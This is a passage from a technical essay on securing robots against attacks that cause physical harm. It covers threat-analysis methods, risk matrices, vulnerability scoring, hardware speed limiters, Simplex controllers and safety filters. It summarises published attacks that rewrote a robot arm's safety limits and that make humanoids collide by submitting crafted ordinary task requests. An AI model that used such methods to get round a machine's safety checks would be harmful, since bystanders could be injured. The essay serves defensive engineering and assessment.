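- It ends too soon, and the robot moves off while a person is still trapped under it.

Finally, the analysts look for the causes of each unsafe command, including deliberate interference. For instance, an intruder might have blocked the stop command or sent the planner a false report that the robot had already stopped.

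STPA-Sec is better suited to the fleet-wide "proceed" command because analysts ask whether a command is unsafe in its circumstances, and even a valid command can be. It takes more preparation, because analysts have to model the whole control structure, including the people and the cloud service. Any link they leave out of the model will also be missing from the results. Bloomfield and colleagues listed a comparison of STPA-Sec with security-informed HAZOP as future work. A small operator could reasonably use STPA-Sec for the stop function and the fleet server, and HAZOP for the sensor links.

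### The threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434

Neither method ranks the hazards it finds. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, includes a ranking method that the operator of a pavement robot can also use.

The analyst first identifies the assets, the things worth protecting, such as the robot's speed setting. For each asset, the analyst describes the damage a breach could cause and a threat scenario that could lead to that damage. The analyst then rates the impact on road users as severe, major, moderate or negligible, with separate ratings for safety, finance, operation and privacy. The safety ratings come from ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles. A severe injury kills or may well kill, a major one is serious but probably survivable, and a moderate one is lighter.

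The analyst then works out the attack paths, the sequences of steps that could bring the threat about, and rates the feasibility of each from very low to high. Where several paths lead to the same threat, the highest feasibility counts, as *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains. A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the operator decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain that risk. The standard's example matrix, as Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) reproduce it in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, is:

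| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the standard's worked example, an attacker fakes the signal that switches off a car's headlamps at night, which could cause a severe crash. With medium feasibility, that gives a risk of 4. Marques and colleagues rated the same threat using data from a public catalogue of attack patterns and got 3. They suggest that their figure may be more realistic, but they had no record of real attacks to check it against.

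Most of the difficulty lies in rating feasibility, for which the standard offers three example approaches. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, explain that the most detailed one adds up points for the effort an attack requires:

$$\text{effort} = \text{time} + \text{expertise} + \text{knowledge} + \text{access} + \text{equipment}$$

Time, for example, scores 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, 17 for up to six months and 19 beyond that. Access scores 0 if the attacker has unlimited access to the target and 10 if access is difficult. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

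### Three threats to the delivery robot

The ratings below depend on assumptions about an invented robot. To remove the speed limit, an attacker must reach the maintenance socket of one robot in the street and defeat the lock on its motor settings. This takes an expert up to a month and requires specialised equipment, and access is difficult because the robot is seldom left alone for long. To falsify the camera input, an attacker designs a printed pattern that hides pedestrians from the robot. This takes an expert about a month and requires a test rig, but anyone can put the pattern up on a sign beside a pavement. To command the whole fleet, attackers must break into the operator's well-defended console. Several experts would need more than six months, though they could work online with ordinary computers.

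| Threat | Worst credible harm | Impact | Effort points | Feasibility | Risk | Risk if feasibility rises one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of the speed limit | A robot hits a child at 6 m/s and fractures the child's skull | Severe | 4 + 6 + 0 + 10 + 4 = 24 | Low | 3 | 4 |
| False camera input | A robot knocks down an older pedestrian at 1.5 m/s and breaks their hip | Major | 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 15 | Medium | 3 | 4 |
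| Command to the whole fleet | Robots drive off kerbs across the city and cause fatal crashes | Severe | 19 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 27 | Very low | 2 | 3 |

The threat that could harm the most people gets the lowest risk value. A single death puts a threat in the "severe" row, so the matrix doesn't reflect that 500 robots could kill more people than one. The operator could add a category above "severe" for harm to many people, or make it a rule to reduce any fleet-wide threat to life, whatever its risk value.

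The last column allows for attackers who use AI, since tools like those that Mayoral-Vilches (2025) describes in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* can guide and even automate attacks on robots. All three values rise by one, so their order stays the same, but the operator may have to act on more of them. If its policy is to reduce every risk of 4 or more, it would not have had to act on any of the three before the adjustment. It would now have to reduce two of them, but still not the risk from the fleet command.

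An adjustment of one level may also be too small. If an AI tool cut the work on the fleet console from more than six months to one month, the time score would fall from 19 to 4 and the total from 27 to 12, even if the work still took several experts. Feasibility would rise from very low to high, and risk from 2 to 5. Ratings are most likely to become outdated for attacks that are hard mainly because they take a long time.

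The choice of approach matters just as much. The simplest of the three rates attacks only by where they come from, with network attacks rated high and those requiring physical access very low. Under that approach, the fleet command would score 5 and removal of the speed limit 2, reversing their order. Breier and Hou show that two of the standard's three approaches rate every attack requiring physical access as very low, however weak the product. This is a poor assumption for a robot that strangers can reach all day.

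### When the person at risk has no controls

Under some standards, including ISO 26262, a hazard rates lower if the people involved can easily prevent the injury. A gradual loss of engine power, for example, rates low because nearly every driver can steer to the side of the road. ISO 26262 also covers people outside the vehicle, but an assessor who thinks mainly of the driver may lower the rating because of an action that a pedestrian cannot take.

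The delivery robot has no driver, and an intruder may have blocked the remote operator's stop command. A rating that assumes the operator can stop the robot would then include a control that the attack has removed. Avoiding a collision would depend on the pedestrian stepping aside, which is harder the faster the robot moves. A pedestrian who notices the robot 5 m away has 3.3 seconds to move if it is travelling at 1.5 m/s, but only 0.8 seconds at 6 m/s. Someone facing the other way may have no time to move.

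An assessor using CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* scale can overlook bystanders. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws. On its scale, a flaw can qualify as negligible if the operator could keep the system safe by actions well within their abilities. Physical harm is a separate criterion, so assessors need to check every criterion and take the worst rating. If they stop at the operator's abilities, they will miss harm to a pedestrian.

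The first version of the scale defined minor and major physical harm as harm to "users (not operators)", which left out passers-by. The second version counts major injuries to "one or more persons", which is a clear improvement. But the accompanying guidance for assessors covers only operators and users.

### The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. The score combines how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw with how an attack would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services. Version 3 does not measure injury. *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) to correct this.

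Their main addition is a safety term, $H$, which is 0 for no physical danger, 0.15 for danger to the environment and 0.35 for danger to people. If the flaw affects only the component that contains it, the impact part of the score becomes

$$\text{impact} = 6.42\,\bigl[\,1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)+1.2H\,\bigr]$$

where $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Danger to people therefore adds about 2.7 points. RVSS also distinguishes between robots that anyone can touch and robots in restricted or isolated areas. In CVSS, an attack requiring physical contact has a weight of 0.2 everywhere, while in RVSS the weight rises to 0.62 if the robot works in public. Other changes raise the score of old flaws that nobody has fixed and allow for flaws in shared software libraries.

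Suppose the delivery robot's maintenance socket has a newly discovered flaw that is easy to exploit and gives full command of the motors. CVSS version 3 scores it like this:

$$\underbrace{8.22\times0.2\times0.77\times0.85\times0.85}_{0.91}+\underbrace{6.42\times0.806}_{5.18}\approx 6.1$$

The flaw's CVSS score is medium. In RVSS, the first term rises to 2.84 because the robot is in public, and the second rises to 7.87 because people could be hurt. The total is 10.7, which is capped at the maximum score of 10. A maintenance team that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first would start with this one if it used RVSS, but would leave it until later if it used CVSS.

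RVSS is less good at showing which robots are more dangerous. The 2018 paper gives a score of 10 both to a flaw in a slow telepresence robot, which the developers thought posed little danger, and to a flaw in industrial arms that could let an attacker disable their safety functions and injure someone. The developers tested RVSS on only four examples, and the paper gives three different multipliers (1.1, 1.2 and 1.3) for a flaw between one and three years old. RVSS also doesn't account for how many robots share a flaw or whether the likely victim is an operator or a passer-by.

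CVSS added safety measures in version 4, as SecurityWeek reported. The values in CERT/CC's *Safety* separate negligible injuries from anything worse. However, the definition in CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* refers to a "human actor or participant" who can be predictably injured, which does not clearly include a passer-by. An operator using any of these scores should write down that it covers bystanders.

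### Whether an attack can have a probability

Risk in the safety sense depends partly on how likely a harm is. A manufacturer can estimate how often a brake will fail by testing thousands of brakes, because the results don't change how the next brake behaves. But attackers respond to defences, publicity and one another. The main objection to rating deliberate attacks is therefore that they have no stable frequency, so any probability assigned to them is invented.

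The historical record is little help. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of humanoid robot security, reported no major publicly documented attacks on humanoids, but an absence of attacks on a new product says little about the next few years. Suppose the delivery fleet runs for a year without an attack. If its 500 robots were independent trials with the same constant chance of attack, the operator could be 95% confident that the annual chance per robot was below

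$$1-0.05^{1/500}\approx 0.6\%$$

One intrusion into the console could affect all 500 robots, so they are not independent, and the operator has seen something closer to one trial than 500. The chance of attack is not constant either, because it could change overnight if someone published a working method.

A probability can express a considered judgement without being a measured frequency, so the objection is weaker than it seems. But nobody can check such a judgement against a record of similar cases, and two competent assessors may disagree widely.

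Defenders of ISO/SAE 21434 can reply that the method doesn't need a probability. *Risk Assessment Graphs* describes feasibility as the ease of carrying out an attack path. An engineer can estimate the time, skill and equipment an attack requires without predicting whether anyone will try it. This is a good reply for an operator deciding which weaknesses to fix first, because among attacks that would do similar harm, it usually makes sense to start with the easiest.

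The reply fails if the operator treats the result as a probability. This is an easy mistake to make, since *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) and *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) both use the word "likelihood" for the feasibility side of the matrix. A manager who sees a risk of 2 for both the fleet command and a worn wheel bearing, and concludes that they are equally acceptable, is comparing the effort an attack takes with how often a bearing fails. How often an attack happens also depends on motive. An easy attack may never happen if nobody gains from it, while an extortionist might spend a year on the fleet console because one success would give them 500 robots to threaten people with.

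Estimates of the effort an attack takes also depend on assumptions about the attacker. Breier and Hou varied these assumptions when they rated the feasibility of one kind of hardware attack, which disturbs a chip while it checks an update. Their ratings covered all four levels, from very low for the first person to attempt the attack to high for someone who follows a published method and owns the device. With major impact, the risk of the same attack on the same product ranged from 1 to 4. They conclude that a feasibility rating is a claim about how well the product resists attack, and they give no credit for resistance until there is evidence for it.

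An attack's feasibility therefore helps decide which repairs to make first, but low feasibility is a weak reason to leave bystanders exposed to a fatal hazard. When the potential harm is severe, it is safer to assume that the attack succeeds and ask what would still prevent the injury. Bloomfield and colleagues partly did this by assuming an expert attacker from the start.

### Signs of a poor assessment

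A reviewer of a risk assessment, including a legally required one, can start by checking who is listed as a possible victim. In the standard's headlamp example, the car hits a narrow, fixed object such as a tree, and the obvious casualties are the people inside. The scenario omits pedestrians on the same dark road. If every victim in the delivery robot's assessment is a customer or a technician, the assessors have left out most of the people the robot passes each day.

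Separate safety and security files are another warning sign. The safety file may state that the robot cannot exceed 1.5 m/s, while the security file records that an intruder could change this limit but lists the consequence as a loss of service. A reviewer should pick one safety claim and ask the security team how an attacker could make it false. If nobody has considered the question, the two teams have probably not worked together.

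The reviewer should also ask which passwords and keys the robots share. The risk of the fleet command was only 2 because the attackers had to break into the console. Suppose instead that every robot held the same credential for the fleet's command service, and that a thief could read it through an open maintenance port on one stolen robot. Breier and Hou's values for that kind of read-out add up to 4 points, which means high feasibility and raises the risk from 2 to 5. An assessment that rated each robot separately would record the theft as the loss of one machine.

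## Limiting the physical harm a compromised machine can do

Assuming that an attack succeeds means assuming that the attacker controls the machine's main computer. The test for every protective measure is then whether it still works when that computer sends the most dangerous command it can. The delivery robot's 1.5 m/s speed limit fails because it exists only in software.

The table starts with the measures that depend least on that computer.

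| Measure | On the delivery robot | What has to remain trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Less mass and power | A lighter body and a smaller motor | Nothing |
| Fixed limits on speed and force | Gearing that tops out at walking pace | The mechanical parts |
| Independent limiter | A separate circuit that cuts drive power above 1.5 m/s | The circuit, its speed sensor and its switch on the motor supply |
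| Safety filter | A program that replaces a dangerous command with the nearest permitted one | The computer that runs it, its settings and the sensor data |
| Checks on the planner | A second model that reviews each plan | The same, plus the planner's description of the surroundings |

Filters and plan checks are still worth having. A gearbox works the same way whether the pavement is empty or has a toddler on it, while a filter can respond to the toddler. Filters and plan checks also keep working through many behaviour breaches, because the software stays intact. But they can't be the only protection against an intruder who can rewrite them.

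### Energy and stopping distance

The delivery robot's stopping distance rises almost as steeply with speed as its kinetic energy does. If the brakes take $\tau = 0.2$ s to respond and then slow the robot at $a = 2$ m/s², it travels

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops.

| | 1.5 m/s | 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 45 J | 720 J |
| Time to stop | 0.95 s | 3.2 s |
| Stopping distance | 0.86 m | 10.2 m |
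| Gap needed if a pedestrian is walking towards the robot | 2.4 m | 15.3 m |

The last row adds the distance the pedestrian covers while the robot brakes. It assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the value set by ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective sensors around machinery. It leaves out the margin that the standard adds for the sensor's resolution. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard to a robot work cell.

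A cheap sensor can detect a person 2.4 m away. Detecting everyone within 15 m is much harder on a pavement, where parked vans, corners and shop doors can hide people from any sensor until they step out. A reliable speed cap makes every later measure easier to build because the machine can stop in a shorter distance and so doesn't need to detect people as far away.

Cutting a machine's speed reduces its kinetic energy more than cutting its mass by the same proportion, because energy rises with the square of speed. The mass includes any load, so 10 kg of shopping raises the energy of a 40 kg machine moving at 1.5 m/s from 45 J to 56 J.

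### How hard a robot may hit someone

Energy figures don't show whether a collision would hurt. The closest thing to an agreed threshold comes from factories, where some robots work beside people without a cage. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, limits the force and pressure these robots may apply to each part of the body. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, includes those limits. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that this standard excludes service robots that interact with the public. The limits therefore do not bind the delivery robot's maker, but they are still a useful comparison.

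Researchers at the University of Mainz supplied much of the data behind the specification by pressing slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until pain began. The specification allows at least twice as much force for an impact shorter than half a second as for longer contact, except on the skull, forehead and face.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct how a force limit becomes a speed limit. They model the robot and the struck body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with a spring of stiffness $k$ between them to represent soft tissue. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, at which point both masses are moving at the same speed. Setting the energy stored in the spring equal to the most the tissue can take without exceeding the force limit $F_{\max}$ gives

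$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}$$

For the thigh and knee, ISO/TS 15066 limits sustained contact to 220 N and brief impact to twice that, 440 N, and gives a stiffness of 50 N/mm. It sets $m_H$ at 75 kg, the mass of a whole body, because a standing person's leg cannot easily recoil. For a 40 kg robot, the formula gives a maximum speed of 0.39 m/s.

The delivery robot's normal speed is 1.5 m/s, almost four times that. At 1.5 m/s the model predicts a peak force of about 1,700 N on the leg, so the robot would exceed the factory limit in normal operation. Exceeding the limit does not necessarily mean injury, because the limit marks the onset of pain, and people walk into each other at similar speeds. But the volunteers were healthy adults, and many people on a pavement are children or frail. Holding a compromised robot to 1.5 m/s makes a collision much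 less dangerous, though it could still hurt someone.

A soft bumper acts as a second spring and could keep the force on the leg below 440 N at 1.5 m/s. It would have to compress by about 12 cm, which would make it bulky but is possible. At 6 m/s it would have to compress by more than two metres. Halving the robot's mass to 20 kg raises the permitted speed only to 0.50 m/s.

If a compromised robot pins someone against a wall, its motors can keep pushing after the first impact, so the lower limit for sustained contact applies. With tyres that grip at 0.7 of the robot's weight, the wheels could push with about 275 N before slipping, more than the 220 N limit for the thigh. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification's speed formula has no separate case for a trapped person, and they recommend treating the trapped body part as immovable. For the delivery robot, that lowers the permitted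 impact speed from 0.39 to 0.31 m/s.

Under the 2025 edition, whoever installs a robot that may touch people must measure the forces and pressures of contact. The delivery robot's maker could use this test, but should run it at the highest speed the motors can reach, because a test at 1.5 m/s only covers contact while the software limit holds.

### Limits in the hardware

The simplest way to stop software from driving a robot at 6 m/s is to build the robot so that it cannot go that fast. A motor's top speed depends on its supply voltage, and the gear ratio determines how fast the wheels turn at that motor speed. Gearing the robot down by a factor of four would cut its top speed to 1.5 m/s, whatever speed the software commanded.

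But the same change would roughly quadruple the force at the wheels, up to the point where the tyres slip, which makes the trapped-pedestrian case worse. The designer therefore has to shrink the motor as well. Climbing a 10% ramp at 1.5 m/s takes about 60 W plus losses, so a small motor is enough. Gearing also does not control a robot that is coasting downhill, so the robot needs brakes that springs apply and electricity releases, which stop the wheels if power is lost.

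These measures make a robot less useful commercially. An operator may want it to cross a wide road quickly, and customers may want it to carry heavier loads. Whoever decides to keep the faster motor should record that a compromised robot could then reach 6 m/s, and that another safeguard has to prevent this.

### An independent limiter

An independent limiter can hold a motor to a safe speed even if the motor is capable of running faster. On the delivery robot, it might be a small circuit with its own wheel-speed sensor and a switch on the motor supply. When the wheels exceed 1.5 m/s, the circuit opens the switch and the spring brakes engage. The main computer can request a lower limit but cannot raise it. The circuit has no network connection and accepts no remote updates, and changing its threshold requires a tool and access to the inside of the casing.

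This would defeat the attack on the maintenance socket described earlier, provided the socket has no connection to the limiter. It would also reduce the harm from a command to the whole fleet, since the intruder could drive the 500 robots only at walking pace instead of at 6 m/s. It would not stop the robots from driving off kerbs, which requires a limit on reach, such as a downward-facing sensor that feeds the same circuit and stops the wheels at a drop.

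Engineers have well-tested ways of building such devices. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, in which a safety controller reads the button and two monitored switches cut the power. Its calculated rate of dangerous failure is $7.35\times10^{-9}$ per hour, or about one in 136 million hours. That figure covers only components that wear out or fail at random. If an intruder could reprogram the controller, the stop might fail the first time anyone needed it, and the calculated rate would not change.

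### The safety limits that software could rewrite

In 2017 the security company IOActive demonstrated that an attacker can override a limiter that is not independent of the machine it limits. Universal Robots makes arms that work beside people, and the companies that install them set limits on force, speed and momentum, along with "safety planes", invisible boundaries that the arm must not cross. IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* describes changing those limits over the network, disabling the boundaries and the emergency buttons, and then moving the arm at will.

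The attack was possible because the robot's main computer could rewrite the file that stored the limits, and because several of the robot's network services accepted commands from anyone who could reach them. The file had a checksum, and installers commonly wrote its value on the machine so that someone could notice a change. But the checksum had the same weakness as the one on Alice's message to Bob, and IOActive produced an altered file whose checksum still matched.

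The researcher worked largely on the manufacturer's simulator, which ran the robot's real control program, and published a video in which the arm swings wildly. Nobody reported an injury, but a study at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal had found that even the UR5, one of the smaller arms, could seriously harm a person. IOActive said the arm's force at slow speed was more than enough to fracture a skull.

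According to Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017), Universal Robots replied that it was aware of the report and that its products "undergo rigorous safety certification". A certified robot could still have the reported flaws, because an assessor can certify that a safety function will survive a broken wire without checking who can edit its settings.

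The 2011 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 had no cybersecurity requirements for robot installations. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires a cyber-threat assessment, measures against unauthorised access to the controls, and protection of safety settings against unauthorised change. It also requires checksums for those settings, though IOActive's altered file shows that checksums alone are not enough.

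TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes another flaw in Universal Robots' software, from 2026 and rated 9.8 out of 10, that lets an attacker run commands on the company's PolyScope 5 system without logging in. That alone doesn't establish that the attacker could change the safety limits, but operators with an arm beside a worker should first find out whether this is possible.

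### The Simplex architecture

A plain speed limiter cannot steer, balance or decide when to brake for a person. The Simplex architecture extends the idea to machines that need more than a cut-off switch. It has three parts:

- The complex controller runs the machine in normal use. It may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify.
- The safety controller does much less, such as braking in a straight line, and is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively.
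- The decision module monitors the machine's state and determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still recover. For the delivery robot, this means braking while the gap to an obstacle is still longer than the stopping distance. If the module waited until the gap was 0.5 m at 1.5 m/s, the robot could not stop in time, even with a fully verified brake.

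Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, worked this out for a rod balanced upright on a rotating arm. They gathered the angles and speeds of the rod and arm into a state $x$ and estimated the region from which the safety controller could always bring the rod back upright:

$$x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1$$

Here $P$ is a matrix computed from a model of the machine. The decision module switches to the safety controller when the left-hand side reaches 1 and switches back only when it falls below 0.1, so that the two controllers don't alternate rapidly.

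One bad command could in principle move the rod from inside this region to an unrecoverable state before the next check. The decision module should therefore test the predicted next state as well as the current one. The team omitted this test because their estimate of the region was cautious and the problem never arose in their experiments. That is reasonable for faults but weaker against an attacker, who can search for such a command.

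### What has to be isolated

Simplex began as protection against faulty controllers, and it only works against attackers if they cannot reach the safety controller or the decision module. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states the condition strictly: the machine is safe only if both run correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the complex controller, a crash of that system can remove all three at once. The safety side therefore needs:

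- processing time and memory that the complex controller cannot take away;
- sensor readings that do not pass through the main computer;
- sole control of the connection to the motors;
- a program and settings that nobody can change over the network.

Designers have separated the two sides to different degrees. *S3A* (2012) describes a version with the safety controller and decision module on their own chip. The decision module monitors the computer's behaviour as well as the machine's movement, so it may catch an intrusion before the machine moves wrongly. Nesti's team put both sides on one chip and separated them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a chip into virtual computers. This saves space and power, but the hypervisor must also resist attack.

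They tested this arrangement on a small wheeled rover that could reach about 3 m/s. The safety side controlled the LiDAR and motors and had no internet access, while the side with the neural network had the camera and the network link. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safety side capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. The team simulated an attack by doubling the neural network's output, so that it could request up to 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s. The rover weaved more than usual, but the safety side capped its speed at the bends, and it reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

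This attack was easy to withstand. The team concede that it may not count as a proper cyberattack, and nobody tried to break through the hypervisor. They had checked the forward zones at nearly full speed, but they kept the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. The rover also obeyed the doubled commands when it was away from obstacles. A delivery robot with only this protection could travel at 6 m/s on an empty stretch of pavement, so it would also need a fixed speed limit.

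Isolation also doesn't protect against false measurements. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a drone system in which both controllers receive the sensor data, so a false reading could mislead both. On the delivery robot, a contact bumper or an ultrasonic rangefinder on the safety side would make such an attack harder.

### What a safety filter calculates

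A safety filter intervenes more gently than Simplex. It adjusts the planner's command only as much as safety requires, so the robot can usually carry on with its task. Out of all the commands the motors can carry out, it rules out those that don't reduce the danger fast enough and picks whichever remaining one is closest to what the planner requested. In symbols:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{\phi}(x,u) \le -D$$

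The planner's command is $u_{\text{ref}}$, and $U$ is the set of commands the motors can carry out. The safety index $\phi$ measures danger in state $x$ and is positive when the robot has broken a safety requirement, for example by coming too close to someone. The rate of change of $\phi$ is $\dot{\phi}$, and $D$ is how fast the filter requires $\phi$ to fall. Some filters impose this condition only once $\phi$ reaches zero, while others always impose a version of it that lets $\phi$ rise slowly while the robot is well clear of danger.

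For the delivery robot, a sensible index compares the gap to the nearest person, $g$, with the distance needed to stop:

$$\phi = g_{\min} + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} - g$$

where $g_{\min}$ is the smallest acceptable gap. As long as $\phi$ is negative, the robot can still stop in time for someone who is standing still. Full braking always brings $\phi$ down, so a safe command always exists.

A humanoid is much harder to protect because it has many joints, each with its own limits, and an elbow may be near one obstacle while a hand is near another. The filter's mathematical guarantee holds only if $\phi$ and $D$ are well chosen and some command satisfies all the conditions at once.

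### Ordinary requests that defeat the filter

In *Not an Accident* (October 2026), Bao, Li and colleagues used this dependence to make humanoids collide with obstacles. Their attacker only submits an ordinary task through the interface that every user has, and never touches the software, sensors or motor commands. The robot can safely complete either the original task or the attacker's task alone. But if it does the attacker's task first, it starts the original one from a different posture, and its filter may then fail. In a hypothetical example, a hospital robot is bringing medicine to a patient when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water on the way.

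The filter can fail in two ways. If $D$ is too small, the robot turns away too slowly. The index usually includes speed as well as distance, so it can fall as required while the arm is still getting closer to the obstacle. If $D$ is too large, the motors may be unable to produce the required motion, and the calculation has no solution. In one case the filter turned the arm away, but the arm was already moving too fast to avoid a collision. Raising $D$ prevented that collision, but raising it further made the attack work again because no available command could satisfy the filter.

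No single setting was right for every posture. Because the filters considered only the next command, they could avoid one danger by moving the robot into a position where it could not escape the next one.

The team tested three basic filter designs and four variants that relax the safety condition when the robot cannot meet it. In simulations with a single obstacle, they found a working attack on each filter. They then chose one attack per filter at random from those suitable for hardware and repeated it on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. All seven attacks caused the same kind of failure as in simulation.

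A third experiment measured how easily an attacker could find such requests. The team's search program, SIREN, and a random search each had 125 simulated attempts per scenario. The paper's results table gives these figures:

| Search method | Scenarios with at least one attack | Attacks found | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 40 of 40 | 1,760 | 35.2% |
| SIREN | 40 of 40 | 3,277 | 65.5% |

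SIREN therefore found 1.86 times as many attacks as random search, although the abstract claims three times as many. The text also refers to 35 scenarios, but the percentages are only consistent with the 40 in the table, which make 5,000 attempts. The random search result may be more worrying, because someone with a copy of the simulation would not need a clever program to find attacks.

The team selected scenarios in which they already knew that an attack existed, so the 65.5% figure does not mean that 65.5% of requests can make a humanoid hit someone. This selection also made the perfect score in the second column almost guaranteed. A failure could also mean that the robot got stuck instead of colliding. In the single-obstacle simulations, the team chose where to put the obstacle as well as what to request, which a hospital visitor usually could not do. If the units in that experiment's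 table are right, the robot cleared the obstacle by less than 3 mm even without an attack.

The attacker also needs to know which filter the robot uses, the filter's settings, where the obstacles are and what task the robot is about to do. Someone who buys the same model of robot could learn the first two. The tests on the real robot used only its upper body and one stationary obstacle, and commercial humanoids do not yet include the filters in their standard configuration. Bao and colleagues say they don't know how common such openings are, and that many scenarios have none.

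The experiments show that a filter's guarantee depends on its settings and the robot's state, and that an outsider can influence that state without breaking into anything. They did not compare robots with and without filters, so they are not evidence for removing one. Two well-meaning users could also produce the same sequence of tasks by chance, so a maker should treat the problem as a safety fault as well as a security one.

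The team's most practical suggestion is to stop users from inserting new tasks among those already scheduled. This makes the robot less flexible, but it also makes it much harder for an attacker to choose the posture from which the next task starts. A full solution would need filters that check several steps ahead and guarantee that a safe command will still exist, which remains an open research problem for humanoids. The attack is less of a threat with the delivery robot, because most of that robot's danger depends on distance and speed, and its limiter would hold any collision to 1.5 m/s.

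### Checks on the planner

Plan checks come last because they can fail if an attacker has corrupted the judge or its description of the surroundings. Feng and colleagues recommend testing plans against physical constraints as well as checking their wording, and backing those tests with hardware safeguards.

For the delivery robot, such a test could reject any route that leaves the pavement except at a marked crossing. If false information led the planner to choose such a route, the test would catch it before the robot moved, whereas a kerb sensor would act only when the robot reached the edge. The test would not stop an intruder who sends commands straight to the wheels.

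### Choosing a safe state

All these measures require a safe state in which to leave the machine. Most factory equipment is safe once its power is cut. EN 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 removes power at once, Category 1 brings the machine to a halt and then removes power, and Category 2 halts it and leaves the power on. A delivery robot with spring brakes has a nearly ideal safe state on a pavement. It can use a Category 0 or Category 1 stop, and the brakes will then hold it in place even if its battery is flat and an intruder has access to its computer.

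Some machines become more dangerous when they lose power. A designer has to work out what such a machine would do if the power failed at the worst moment, and which parts must keep working to prevent harm. Those parts need the same protection from the main computer as a limiter does.

A robot cleaning the outside of a window stays up by suction, so cutting all its power could drop it on someone below. In its safe state, the wheels stop and the suction fan keeps running. The wheels and fan therefore need separate circuits, and no network command should be able to switch off the fan's circuit. A rope has to hold the machine once the battery runs out. Flaws have already been found in one such cleaner, so the rope should be the main safeguard.

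A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power, so Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a Unitree G1 in which a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a safety controller signal the robot to halt and stand still. They cut the communication link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Their worst-case estimate of about 1.1 seconds assumes ordinary wireless delay. Including the full time the system waits before treating the link as lost raises the estimate to about 1.3 seconds, which agrees with the slowest test. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 m in that time, and the cell measured 3 m by 1.5 m.

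The twelve successes are encouraging, but the robot's software was intact in all of them. The humanoid needs its balance controller to stand still, and that controller runs on an onboard computer not built to safety standards. If an intruder controls that computer, the designer cannot count on the humanoid having any safe state. Like a four-legged robot, it can also topple if it halts abruptly mid-step, because it may have to put its foot down before it can stop safely.

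Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, try to keep the robot in states from which it can stop. They define the chance of a successful stop from state $x$ as

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr(\text{stable stance in time, with no fall or collision on the way} \mid x)$$

and train a neural network to estimate it from simulated stops. When the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the robot starts its stopping routine while it still can. This is the Simplex switching rule with a learned boundary. It inherits the usual weakness of learned components, since the team trained it on the states that occur in a known task and place, and an attacker would have every reason to take the robot somewhere else. Ding and colleagues, who share three authors with that paper, add that such a monitor doesn't supply the failure rate that certification requires.

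Until someone can isolate and certify the balance controller, distance protects people better than an emergency stop does. The gap should be at least the robot's height plus however far it might stagger. Where that is impossible, as in a home, a lighter and shorter robot is better than a more elaborate stop.

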